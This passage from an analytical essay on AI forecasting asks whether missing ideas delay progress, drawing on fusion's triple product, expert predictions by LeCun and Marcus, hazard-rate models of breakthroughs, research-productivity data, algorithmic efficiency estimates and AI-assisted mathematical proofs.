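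The chip should have been the easier case, because its transistors behave predictably and the researchers could record all of them at once. But Jonas and Kording say that damaging transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game. So the result is a reason to be cautious about popular methods, but it doesn't prove that the approach can't work.

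The simulated chip also gives some support to the other side. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011), a reply to Allen, argues much as Hanson does that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Anyone could run the simulated chip without knowing what a register is. But the people who built the simulator knew exactly what a transistor does with its inputs, and nobody knows that much about each neuron in a brain.

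Whether brain science has a conceptual bottleneck therefore depends on the goal. Researchers who want to simulate a brain mostly lack measurements, which better instruments could supply. Explaining how a brain works seems to require ideas that larger maps won't provide. Optimistic forecasts about brain science have a poor record. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which he helped to found, ran from 2013 to 2023 and ended without producing one. *Hierarchies of description* judges that large-scale data mining of this sort has brought very limited progress.

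A fair test of the simulation route would be whether a virtual fly, built from wiring and measured cell properties, learns to avoid a smell about as quickly as a living fly. If researchers had all the measurements and the virtual fly still failed, that would suggest something more than data was missing.

### Fusion's triple product

Allen and Greaves also named nuclear fusion as a field where discovery doesn't follow an orderly curve, but fusion's main measure of progress rose faster than Moore's law for 25 years.

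A fusion reactor has to keep fuel hot and dense for long enough that the reactions release more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. The triple product multiplies the three quantities together:

triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

Confinement time is roughly how long the fuel holds its heat. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) compiled experimental results going back to the 1950s in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. The table shows some of the best results from tokamaks, which hold the fuel in a ring-shaped magnetic field. Physicists give the temperature in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees.

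| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10^16 | |
| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10^19 | 11 months |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 years |
| 1991 | JET, Britain | 6.1 × 10^20 | 3 years |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10^20 | 9 years |

Over the whole period the record rose 40,000-fold, doubling every 20 months on average. ITER, the tokamak under construction in France, is designed for 7.4 × 10^21. Someone extrapolating the average trend in 1995 would have expected that level around 2000. Wurzel and Hsu give 2039 as ITER's projected date, and no tokamak has beaten the 1995 record.

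The last column should have made a forecaster suspicious, because the doubling time had been lengthening since the 1970s. The triple product was also becoming a less useful measure. TFTR's record plasma was hotter than is ideal for fusion, and it returned only 16 per cent of the power used to heat it. In 1997 JET returned 63 per cent with a triple product about 40 per cent lower. A forecaster who wanted a date for fusion power would have done better to track the energy gain, the ratio of fusion energy produced to heating energy supplied.

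JET's results in 2021 and 2023 were lower still on both measures, but its operators were aiming for long pulses and practice for ITER, not for either record. One pulse produced 59 megajoules in 2021 and another produced 69 in 2023, each the most energy from any fusion experiment up to then.

### What fusion was short of

Progress in fusion seems to have slowed because of a shortage of money made worse by hard engineering, more than for lack of an idea. Physicists knew they could raise the triple product further by building a larger tokamak or one with stronger magnets. In 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to pursue what became ITER, whose present design dates from 2001. The partners then argued about the site and the cost, and construction ran into trouble with parts that didn't fit and cooling pipes that cracked. The US Congress had already cut the country's fusion budget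 by about a third in 1996, and TFTR closed the year after.

New ideas did matter during the years of fast progress. In 1982 Friedrich Wagner found that the plasma in a German tokamak could jump into a state that held its heat about twice as long. Nobody had predicted this, and designers have relied on it ever since. With several more discoveries of that size after 1995, the existing machines might have gone further. So we can't rule out a missing idea as part of the explanation for the slowdown, but there were always ways to make progress without one.

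Laser fusion is a more mixed case. The National Ignition Facility in California heats a pellet of fuel with 192 laser beams, and its managers planned by 2012 to get more energy out than the lasers put in. Wurzel and Hsu list a gain of 0.03 in 2017, 0.69 in August 2021, 1.5 in December 2022 and 4.13 in April 2025. The computer models had been too optimistic about how evenly the pellet would collapse. Researchers fixed this over a decade with smoother capsules, better-timed pulses and somewhat more laser energy, which fits Aaronson's picture of many small keys better than his picture of one large key. A forecaster looking at a chart of gain in 2020 would have seen almost no progress. Gain then rose abruptly, because once the fuel starts to heat itself, a small improvement in the collapse produces a lot more energy.

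The gain of 4.13 counts as input only the laser light that reaches the target. Each shot takes about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, and the best one returned 8.6. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) describes such measures as only one of many equally important factors in whether a design can become a commercial power plant. The reactor also has to survive years of neutron bombardment and make some of its own fuel.

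The best hope of ending the tokamak stall came from outside the field. In 1986 two physicists in Zurich discovered materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Magnets made from such materials became strong enough for a compact tokamak only in about 2021. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is using them in a machine called SPARC. Wurzel and Hsu list SPARC for 2027, with projected figures that multiply to about 6 × 10^21. It will be a good test of the diagnosis, because if the magnets work as planned and the plasma still falls far short of breaking even, physicists lacked something more important than money.

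### Broad ability without a theory of cognition

Language models have learned to write programs, translate and pass professional exams, even though nobody has yet developed the theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary.

Engineers trained these models rather than building them piece by piece. They had a large network predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, while an automatic procedure adjusted billions of numbers to improve the predictions. They relied on computing and data instead of a theory of how people think. They did need new ideas, including the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017, but these ideas were about training networks efficiently and don't explain human thinking.

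AI has also passed obstacles that people described in much the same terms. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense using sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." He thought that working out whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase would require knowledge of the world and some reasoning. Within about nine years, language models were getting roughly 90 per cent of such questions right. The test turned out to be easier than Levesque had hoped, as such tests often do, which is a reason to be careful about the next one.

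Allen and Greaves can still say that they meant more than broad ability, since the software that would "spark the singularity" may need more. Their claim would then remain open. But it no longer supports adding decades to a forecast because we lack a theory, since the same reasoning would have ruled out software that exists today.

The report of a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence makes a similar claim. In its chapter on robots and other agents with bodies, AAAI (2025) argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge people take for granted, and that the common sense an agent needs in the real world "can only come from interaction". It also says, on the same page, that having a body is sufficient for learning about cause and effect but "not strictly necessary". These two statements are hard to combine into a prediction, and the chapter finds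 no intrinsic obstacle to building such agents in any case.

### What text can't teach

Since 2022, several prominent researchers have argued that language models lack something essential. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made some of the clearest claims.

In January 2022, Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object resting on a table will move if someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Models released before the end of that year could correctly say what would happen to the object. The claim had the merit of being specific enough to disprove quickly.

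In 2023 he offered a mathematical argument. Suppose each word a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course. The chance that an answer of n words is right is then

P = (1 − e)^n

If e is one in ten thousand, an answer of 10,000 words has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 100,000 words has practically none. LeCun concluded that the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign. But reasoning models, which arrived the following year, do better on hard problems when they write more. The formula assumes that mistakes can't be undone, whereas a model that notices a mistake can correct it. LeCun's defenders could call reasoning models a redesign, though these models still produce one word after another in the way he criticised.

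At Davos in January 2025, Yann LeCun predicted that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use language models of the current kind as the central component of an AI system. That prediction can be checked in January 2030. Almost two years after he made it, these models are still the central component of the leading systems.

Yann LeCun's recent statements are harder to test. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, describes why he considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in the physical world. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, recounts that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that the next breakthrough would come from world models. He granted that language models do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. A month later, a language model helped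 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Whether the proof counts against his prediction depends on whether he had meant to exclude mathematics from it.

LeCun pointed to two things that would count as evidence: no robot can do a new task without any training, and no car can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. The teenager has also spent about seventeen years watching how things move, and LeCun would say that text lacks the knowledge gained that way. If a system built around a language model learned to drive on any road from a comparable amount of practice, he would be wrong. He hasn't given a time frame for this prediction.

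### Marcus's wall and his five tests

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay in March 2022 called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The growth in METR's time horizons shows that the title was wrong as a forecast about the pace of progress.

Marcus also argued in the essay for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. This argument has held up better. Current models routinely write and run programs, and Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasises that the Riemann proof relied on Lean, a symbolic proof checker, and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it. But if hybrids were the missing idea, they weren't much of a bottleneck, because the symbolic tools already existed and developers only had to connect models to them.

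Two months after the wall essay, Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five things that he said AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain what is going on and why
- read a novel and answer questions about its plot and characters
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description by a non-expert
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

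Marcus would concede if AI managed three of the tasks. An answer to the fourth question should likewise give a date, a list of tasks and a pass mark. Three years before the deadline, the proof test is the closest to being met. Models now write very long proofs in Lean, though "any" proof is a high bar. AI agents regularly write programs longer than 10,000 lines, but the programs must also be free of bugs, which few human programmers could promise of their own. The results for films and novels will probably depend on who sets the questions. No robot is close to passing the cooking test. Marcus could therefore lose the bet on reading and writing tasks alone and still be right that AI lacks something it needs for work in the physical world.

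Marcus doesn't accept the Riemann proof as a sign of general intelligence. He compares it to Deep Blue's victory at chess, and stresses that Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who worked with the AI, guided it for months. He also says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields. The evidence so far agrees with him, including METR's two tests of judgment. (He was less lucky with the proof's length. He gave it as 250,000 pages, a figure that Alpöge admitted the next day was a joke, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. It is about 60,000.)

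The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is evidence against judging how far off a solution is by how hard the problem feels. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### The 2025 survey

The most widely quoted evidence of expert doubt comes from the same AAAI panel's survey of other people in the field. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes the panel as 24 experienced researchers, led by Francesca Rossi, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025. TechSpot reports that 76 per cent of the survey's 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area.

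That is a useful record of opinion, but it is too vague to be proved wrong as a prediction. It gives no date, and "current approaches" could mean larger versions of the 2024 models or anything built from neural networks. If AGI arrived in 2031 from a language model with a new way of storing memories, the 76 per cent could say that the new memory method was the missing idea, and the rest could say that it was a routine improvement.

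The panel's list of weaknesses is easier to compare with later systems. The Decoder lists long-term planning, continuous learning, structured memory for past events, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world. Planning has improved most. The longest time horizon that METR had measured grew nearly fiftyfold between the panel's report and autumn 2026. Developers achieved this by training models on longer tasks and giving them better tools, without a new theory of planning. The objection that models lack continuous learning is still unresolved.

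### Learning on the job

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel made that objection in detail in a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show, and rated them five out of ten at simple jobs such as picking clips. He was more bothered that they never got better. A human editor notices small mistakes and learns what the audience likes, while a model keeps nothing from a session after it ends. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one attempt and handing written notes to the next.

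Patel would bet at even odds that by 2028 an AI will be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, and at the same odds that by 2032 one will learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He also bet against two Anthropic researchers who expected AI to handle such a tax return by the end of 2026. METR's tasks don't settle that bet, because they involve no other people. The leading models failed in Epoch AI's trial of real work. That result is closer to what Patel expected than to what the optimists expected, but it doesn't show that poor learning was the reason for the failure.

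Commenters on Patel's essay disputed whether this is a missing idea. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that people improve at work by noticing what went well and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, can in principle do the same. He said that models are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples, but that both gaps are a matter of degree and are shrinking. He estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10^23 operations of computing, compared with 10^27 for training runs he expected soon. On those figures, AI training could match human learning even if it were about three thousand times less efficient than a brain. One of the AI 2027 forecasters gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected AI to speed up the research.

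If the gap is one of degree, the number of examples a model needs to learn a new job should fall steadily from year to year. If an idea is missing, that number should stay well above the human level however much computing power developers add. Nobody seems to publish it regularly, though it would be more informative than another benchmark score. In December, Patel (2025) pointed to a cruder sign, which was that AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models particular skills, such as using Excel. He argued that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job by themselves, so companies that keep buying it presumably don't expect that change soon.

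Two well-known researchers gave Patel estimates late in 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that AGI was a decade away and called the remaining problems "tractable, but they're still difficult", which suggests that they require a lot of work more than a new concept. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, said that the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. He thinks that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they cope badly with situations unlike their training, and that a hundred times more computing would not transform this. Sutskever and LeCun both run companies whose prospects depend on there being something left to discover, while companies that sell language models have reason to say there isn't.

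Sutskever's claim about computing has barely been tested, because nobody has yet trained a model with a hundred times the computing used for the models available when he spoke. The proofs and week-long tasks of 2026 show much greater ability, but mostly on the kinds of work that developers can train for, where he would expect it. When Patel asked him how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a person, Sutskever said five to twenty years.

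## Estimating how long a breakthrough will take

Sutskever's estimate of five to twenty years has no probabilities attached, so a forecaster can't yet combine it with a trend. Forecasters usually solve this with a hazard rate, the chance per year that somebody finds the missing idea, given that nobody has found it yet.

### Hazard rates and waiting times

If the hazard rate h never changes, the chance that the idea is still missing after t years is e^(−ht), and the average wait is 1/h. A breakthrough that takes ten years on average has a hazard rate of 0.1. It has an even chance of arriving within seven years and a 14 per cent chance of taking more than twenty.

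Suppose a goal requires three breakthroughs like this, and researchers can't begin on one until they have made the one before. The chance of having all three after t years is

P = 1 − e^(−ht) × (1 + ht + (ht)²/2)

The terms in the last bracket cover the cases in which researchers have made none, one or two of the breakthroughs. After twenty years ht is 2, so P is 1 − 0.135 × 5, or 32 per cent. If separate teams can work on all three breakthroughs at once, each team has an 86.5 per cent chance of succeeding within twenty years, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.865³, or 65 per cent.

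| Breakthroughs needed | Chance within 20 years | Even chance after |
|---|---|---|
| One | 86% | 7 years |
| Three, side by side | 65% | 16 years |
| Three, in sequence | 32% | 27 years |
| Three, in sequence, at twice the rate | 76% | 13 years |
| Five, in sequence | 5% | 47 years |

The time to a breakthrough depends heavily on how many ideas are missing and how quickly researchers find them. Doubling the number of researchers won't double the rate of discovery if many of them repeat each other's work.

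The same mathematics can test whether a stated range makes sense. Suppose Sutskever meant a 10 per cent chance of success within five years and a 10 per cent chance of waiting more than twenty. A single idea with a constant hazard rate can't produce that range, because if it has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within five years, it also has a 10 per cent chance of taking more than 109 years. Four discoveries in sequence, averaging a little under three years each, would give a range of 5 to 19 years. Anyone who gives a range that narrow is assuming that the remaining work comes in several steps, or that they know roughly how hard it is.

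In practice nobody knows the rate, and a long wait is evidence that it is low. Suppose the average wait for some idea is equally likely to be ten years or a hundred. The chance of finding it in the first decade is 36 per cent. If thirty years pass without success, the probability that the average wait is ten years falls from 50 per cent to 6 per cent, and the chance of finding the idea in the following decade is 13 per cent.

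A forecaster can combine these figures with doubts about whether the bottleneck is real. If she sees a 50 per cent chance that it is real, and otherwise expects the trend to produce the event within twenty years, she should put the total chance of the event in that time at 50 + 0.5 × 32, or 66 per cent.

### Where a rate can come from

The most direct way to estimate the wait for a breakthrough is to look at how often the field has had them. If only the transformer and reasoning models count as breakthroughs in AI, there were two in the ten years to 2024, or one every five years on average. Even if that list is right, two events in ten years are compatible with a true average wait of anywhere from 19 months to 28 years. Other people would count half a dozen in the same decade, and nobody knows whether the next one is as hard as the earlier ones were.

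Experts can supply a rate directly, but their answers depend on how the question is framed. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. The median was 2116 when the question was about every occupation, although an occupation is made up of tasks.

Mathematics offers a larger sample, because mathematicians usually know when a conjecture was posed and when it was settled. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts listed the conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Leaving out the open ones would have made the waits look too short, so the group used a method from medical studies that accounts for patients still alive when the study ends. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years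 fitted the results closely. On that curve, a conjecture has a 0.6 per cent chance of being settled in any year it remains open, an 11 per cent chance of being settled within twenty years of being posed, and an average wait of 169 years.

Bergal points out that the sample is badly skewed. Particularly hard conjectures tend to become famous, and hardly anyone remembers one that was proved a month later, which makes the waits look too long. But people may also forget old unsolved conjectures, which would make the waits look too short. The data also contain few very long waits, so the end of the curve is unreliable.

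The good fit to an exponential is a little surprising, because mathematicians should solve the easier problems first, which would make the hazard rate fall as a group of conjectures ages. But the number of mathematicians has grown greatly, which pushes the rate up, and the two effects may have roughly cancelled out. If so, the historical average understates today's rate even without AI. The data also predate the AI systems that have begun to solve open problems, including the three posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August.

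A fairer estimate would start from a list of open problems fixed in advance and count how many are settled. At 0.6 per cent a year, mathematicians would settle three or four out of a hundred in six years. Even an exact rate for mathematics would be only a rough guide to how long it will take to find the missing concepts in AI, because a conjecture states precisely what has to be proved or disproved.

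### More researchers for the same growth

Even a well-measured rate may not last if ideas get harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this with a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that higher salaries don't look like more research. It then divides the growth rate by that number to get research productivity.

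| Subject | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, since the early 1970s | up 18 times | down 18 times |
| US corn yields, 1969–2009 | up about 23 times | down about 50 times |
| New drugs approved in the United States, since 1970 | up 9 times | down 5 times |
| US economy, since the 1930s | up 23 times | down 41 times |

The number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35 per cent a year, but only because the industry employed ever more researchers. The corn figures count only research on better seeds, and the decline is smaller when research on crop protection, such as pesticides, is included. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved from particular diseases with the research on them. For cancer, the yield of research fell by less than 1 per cent a year when they counted scientific papers and by almost 6 per cent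 when they counted clinical trials. The yield fell in nearly all their cases, but how fast it fell depends on the measure.

Chip research did get harder, as Allen and Greaves argued, but chips still improved along the trend Kurzweil described. Research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year while the number of researchers grew by about 7 per cent, so the rate of progress, which is the product of the two, didn't change.

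The trouble comes when the number of researchers stops growing. Suppose that had happened to chips, and that research productivity continued to fall by the same proportion with every doubling of the transistor count. Growth of 35 per cent a year is a continuous rate of 0.30, and after t years the rate would be

0.30 / (1 + 0.067t)

where 0.067 is the yearly rate at which research productivity was falling before the freeze. After 15 years growth has halved, and a doubling takes 4.6 years instead of 2.3. Over 30 years the transistor count rises 140-fold, compared with 8,100-fold if the number of researchers keeps growing. (In the earlier growth equation, this is the case where p is about 0.8.) Progress never stops, but a forecaster who kept extending the old exponential would be wrong by a factor of nearly sixty.

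In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, an economist asks why constant percentage growth per researcher should be the benchmark. By the early 2010s a chip held roughly 400,000 times as many transistors as in 1971. Measured by transistors added per year, each researcher had become about 20,000 times more productive. For forecasting, though, percentage growth is usually the relevant measure, because someone counting the doublings left before a threshold needs to know how much research the next one will take. In chips, each doubling has taken more research than the last.

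### New drugs per billion dollars

Drug research is a striking case of falling returns. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues divided the number of new drugs approved in the United States by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. The number of drugs per billion dollars had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore". Over the same decades, the tools got far better. Chemists could make many more compounds and test them much faster, and the cost of reading DNA fell sharply.

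As with life expectancy, the exponential growth in genetic data did not carry over to the result that patients care about.

Missing ideas are only part of the explanation. A new drug for stomach ulcers has to beat the good, cheap ones that patients already take, so past success makes the next approval harder. Regulators also demand more evidence than they did in 1950, which requires larger, more expensive trials. The measure counts every approved drug as one, whether it cures hepatitis C or slightly improves on an existing pill. Because development takes a decade or more, dividing this year's approvals by this year's spending compares the results of old research with the cost of new research.

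The decline also became irregular soon after it was named. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and others reported that the yield per dollar had begun to rise around 2010. They attributed this partly to better knowledge of which genes cause which diseases. Bloom and colleagues' drug series shows a similar turn, with research productivity falling elevenfold by 2007 and then partly recovering. American regulators approved about 50 new drugs a year from 2018 to 2024, compared with about 22 a year from 2005 to 2010.

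Spending also rose, so the number of new drugs per dollar improved much less than the total number. Companies have also moved towards cancers and rare diseases, where trials can be smaller. The consultancy Deloitte estimated that developing a drug still cost the twenty largest companies an average of $2.2 billion in 2024. Their expected return on research had recovered from 1.2 per cent in 2022 to 5.9 per cent, partly because of the new obesity drugs. A forecast that extrapolated Eroom's law from 2010 would have been too pessimistic.

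### Algorithmic progress in AI

AI research provides some of the best evidence that ideas can add up to a fast trend. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing it takes each year to train a model of a given ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 tests, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

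C = k × log F + b

where C is a model's ability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the methods. Better methods raise b, so a developer can reach the same ability with less computing.

As in chess, computing and methods improved together. To separate their effects, Ho and colleagues looked at families of models that Meta trained in the same way at different sizes. Within a family b is fixed, so differences in ability come from computing alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. On this estimate, the computing needed for a given ability falls to about a sixth every year, halving about every four and a half months.

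The estimate depends heavily on which family supplies k.

| Model family | k | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times |

A lower k means that extra computing explains less of the improvement and better methods explain more. Including statistical error, the range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain per year.

Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and a study of prices, which imply that the computing needed halves every six to eight months. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the researchers behind two of the estimates guesses that the gain is now about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. He also reports a serious objection from Parker Whitfill,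 that the statistical models assume every company has equally good methods at any given time. Because this is false, one of the earlier estimates could be as much as nine times too high.

None of these figures shows that the progress was smooth, because each is an average over several years. The record of abilities is more informative on that point. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024, around the time developers were moving to reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found a break at the same date, but their test also found breaks in 38 per cent of simulated records that had none. If the break is real, it is a good example of one idea changing a trend. Even so, when Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024, just before the first reasoning model, their forecast was only slightly too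 low a year later.

### A few large innovations or many small ones

A trend made of many small improvements should continue even if some of them come late, as in Kurzweil's gas analogy. If a few large innovations produced most of the gains, the next one might take decades.

One study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In a later paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing the model needed to predict text equally accurately. Most of the newer components saved less than half the computing, and together they made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlapped.

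Two larger changes accounted for most of the rest. Switching from the LSTM, the standard network design for language before 2017, to the transformer contributed a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing a computing budget between a bigger model and more training text contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes make up 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the total gain of 3,360 times that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

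Both changes help large models more than small ones, which explains how so few ideas could produce a steady trend. In these experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so its advantage grew about 2.6 times with each tenfold increase in computing. The computing used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, which would have raised the advantage by roughly 80 per cent a year without any new ideas. Someone measuring efficiency over time would see exponential growth and could easily attribute it to a steady supply of discoveries.

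That gives the sceptics a good answer to the argument from smooth past progress. It also shows that one breakthrough can keep producing gains for years, as long as developers keep adding computing power. But the evidence is weaker than the 88 per cent figure suggests. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and Epoch AI notes that reaching the models of 2023 meant extrapolating the results across five powers of ten. The experiments also left out most improvements in training data and everything developers do to a model after its initial training.

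The many small improvements may come from better data. Developers now filter their training text carefully, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions on practice tasks. One early technique trained a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the computing, not counting the computing used to train the larger model. This kind of progress depends much more on large amounts of work and money than on rare insights.

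The abilities of recent models are hard to explain by growth in computing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in abilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25. Even a fivefold increase would only double the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which is far too little to account for the progress since GPT-4. Kaplan also says that public estimates of his company's computing have usually been too high. If that is true of recent models, outsiders have credited computing with some gains that came from better methods. He still calls computing perhaps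 the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

Growing computing also inflates the measurements less when people make them more often. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and the old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the second model. The gain looks like a factor of 3.3. If the company instead tests the new methods at the 2025 level of computing, the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, a gain of 2.5. The inflation is modest because computing only tripled between the two measurements, whereas the comparison with the LSTM spans many years of growth. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress over short periods like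 this, and he asks them to publish the results of both tests.

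## Allowing for AI that does research

Allen and Greaves wrote as if only people could make discoveries. Progress would then depend on the number of trained researchers and how fast they can think. A company can avoid both limits by running thousands of copies of an AI researcher around the clock. But this would lead to a missing concept sooner only if AI can find new concepts as well as apply old ones. The first good evidence on this came from mathematics in 2026.

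### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prized the problem partly because a proof would almost certainly need "a new type of mathematics" or an unknown connection between two areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Tao was describing a conceptual bottleneck, which few people were better placed to judge, and the proof came out eight months later.

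Levent Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered Claude to the real setting that most resembled it. Claude then did most of the rest, including parts of number theory that Alpöge says he knows little about. It suggested, among other things, linking about √x copies of a standard construction, where x is the number up to which primes are counted. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this result seems to have needed its human guide, unlike other recent ones. Most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October were produced by its AI from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

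Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and no ordinary paper. A computer can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones, but Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that someone may have translated the theorem into Lean wrongly, so that the proof establishes something else. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out. They used a statement of the hypothesis that was already in Lean's standard library, where number theorists had vetted it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of them took less than 28 minutes.

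The same day, another mathematician announced a 940-page proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Nobody can run a proof checker on it, so people have to read it. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems.

Understanding the computer proof is taking much longer than checking it. Rubinstein's (2026) 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, written with three AI systems, still takes thirteen statements for granted. But five days after the proof's release, Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and it passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

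It is too early to know how new the ideas are. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) places the difficulty in a single estimate, a limit on certain sums over the primes, and the steps from there to the hypothesis are well understood. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. That sounds more like Tao's new connection than his new type of mathematics. Williams writes that nobody can yet say whether the proof contains ideas that will help elsewhere.

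### Unique Games and matrix multiplication

There is better evidence of a new idea in the case of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns problems such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Finding the best answer can take impossibly long, so programmers settle for methods that guarantee a fairly good one. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, guaranteeing an answer even slightly better than these methods do is as hard as finding the best one.

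OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on 6 October, with a Lean version that computers can check. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) counted it as one of 372 results that day and added that people had understood almost none of them. OpenAI names no human authors on these papers, so outsiders can't tell how much its staff contributed.

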